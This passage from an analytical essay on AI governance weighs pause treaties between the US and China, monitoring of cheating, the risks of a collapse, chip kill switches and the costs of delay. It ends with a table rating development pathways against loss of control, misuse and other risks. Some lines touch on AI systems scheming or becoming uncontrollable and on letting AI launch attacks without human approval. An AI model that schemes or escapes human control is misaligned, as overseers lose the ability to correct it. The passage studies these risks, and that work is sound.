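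The leading country can hold back alone for a while without losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's work. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. But in the model, slowing the leader with a monthly ceiling on its risk reduces the danger from its own AI but increases the total danger if the follower keeps racing, because the two can then draw level when both have very capable systems.

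If both countries stop, each saves money and faces less danger, but each could still gain by cheating. Their computing power also keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheat could reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. The leader needs more monitoring as its warning time shrinks, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last about 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

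Plan A's main pause would last five years, and in Gan's model warning time shrinks as computing power grows. It would shrink more slowly under Plan A, because computing power would grow by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2 a year during the pause, compared with 4 in the model. However, Plan A would let China nearly match the United States in computing power, and in the model a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The model's numbers come from a scenario, so its dates are much less useful than the relationship between more hardware and less warning.

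### If a pause collapses

The growing stock of hardware also makes the end of an agreement more dangerous. Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, gives figures for Plan A, under which total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much computing power would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year before the agreement would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use, and a cheat could adopt them all at once.

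Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the plan's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Whether that makes the plan worse than an immediate race depends on how dangerous the race would be. Suppose a pause that holds carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that all of the 48% are outright collapses. If an immediate race carries a 40% risk, the plan is better as long as the risk after a collapse is below about 73%. If an immediate race carries a 15% risk, the risk after a collapse has to be below about 20%. People who are very worried about the present race therefore have more reason to accept a fragile treaty than people who are moderately worried.

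Plan A's remedy is to destroy the new hardware if the deal ends. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes switches that each side could use to disable the other's chips. It also describes building data centres in third countries, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's data centres without bombing the other's territory.

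Forethought raises three problems. First, inspectors might take days to notice cheating, by which time the cheat could have finished its model or copied it elsewhere. Second, the cheat could prepare to defend its data centres. Third, the other side might decide not to retaliate. If the United States cheated, China could have both countries' data centres destroyed, or it could keep its own and race. Having them destroyed would also mean losing factories and robots, which would wreck much of China's economy, and it might not improve China's chances of winning.

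Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would mean almost a 10% chance of destroying much of the world economy by mistake within ten years. Governments would also be handing over a decision to use force, which most of the intermediate proposals would leave to people.

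Another option is to freeze the supply of chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. This leaves less hardware for a sudden race. But better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than data centres do, and the resulting models may reason in ways that people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software, because governments could add chips later. That is a strong argument, since governments would be very hard to persuade to destroy data centres they had already built. However, a freeze would give up much of the rapid growth that is supposed to maintain public support for the treaty.

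### Harms that would last longer

Delaying AGI also prolongs dangers that it might remove. At today's rate, about 620 million people die every ten years. Nobody knows how many of them an earlier AGI would save, and good medical tools could save some without AGI.

A slower path also leaves more time for other catastrophes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Toby Ord's estimates, from *The Precipice*, of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century: 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. Together these come to about 8%, compared with 10% for AI. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, a ten-year delay adds a little under one percentage point of risk. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to 9%, even if a successful superintelligence would end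 all the other risks at once.

The real risk is unlikely to be so even over time. Biological tools are spreading quickly, so the next few decades may be more dangerous than average. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth makes each year more dangerous but can still lower the total risk. Richer societies spend more on safety, so they may get through the dangerous period sooner. That argument works only if safety keeps up with growth, and people who want to slow AI doubt that it will.

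*Introducing Plan A* adds nuclear war, collapsing fertility and "mirror life" (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules) to the dangers that grow while people wait. It concludes that these dangers justify limiting the delay to decades rather than centuries. Bostrom's models, which count only people alive today, favour much shorter delays.

### The pathways compared

The ratings are relative to the current AI race and assume that developers follow each pathway's rules. For delay, "higher" means that people wait longer for benefits and for protection from other dangers.

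| Risk | Narrow and tool AI | Predictors without goals | Specialised services | Bounded general systems | Staged development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Lower: systems lack breadth or autonomy | Lower: no goals to pursue, if the training works at scale | Disputed: each task is bounded, but the network may act like an agent | Lower: training rewards fewer hidden schemes | Lower: people have time to fix faults, if safety research is productive |
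| Misuse | Unchanged: many biological tools are narrow already, and few have safeguards | Disputed: a guardrail can block harmful answers, but its owner can remove it | Unchanged: services work for harmful clients too, though operators can watch for them | Lower: filtered models know less about weapons | Lower: defenders can prepare before wide release |
| Concentration of power | Disputed: tools obey their owners but need operators who can refuse | Disputed: the system can't act alone, but its owner controls the guardrail | Disputed: many suppliers could share power, but a few firms own the underlying models | Unchanged: the owner can usually lift the bounds | Disputed: more firms catch up, but governments gain control over chips |
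| Gradual disempowerment | Lower: people stay necessary while the rules last | Unchanged: good predictions can replace human judgement | Unchanged: services can replace workers task by task | Unchanged: a safe agent can still take a job | Disputed: institutions have time to adapt, but most jobs still go |
| War and racing | Disputed: narrow systems threaten rivals less, but rivals may keep agents | Unchanged: rivals can't easily see that a system has no goals | Unchanged: services can speed up everyone's AI research | Unchanged: rivals can't easily check limits inside a model | Disputed: a treaty calms rivals while it holds, but a collapse could start a faster race |
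| Benefits delayed | Higher: people remain the bottleneck in much of the economy | Higher: developers must train new models, and people must run the experiments | Unchanged: the network could do nearly every task | Higher: some discoveries lie outside the bounds | Higher: the strongest systems arrive years later |
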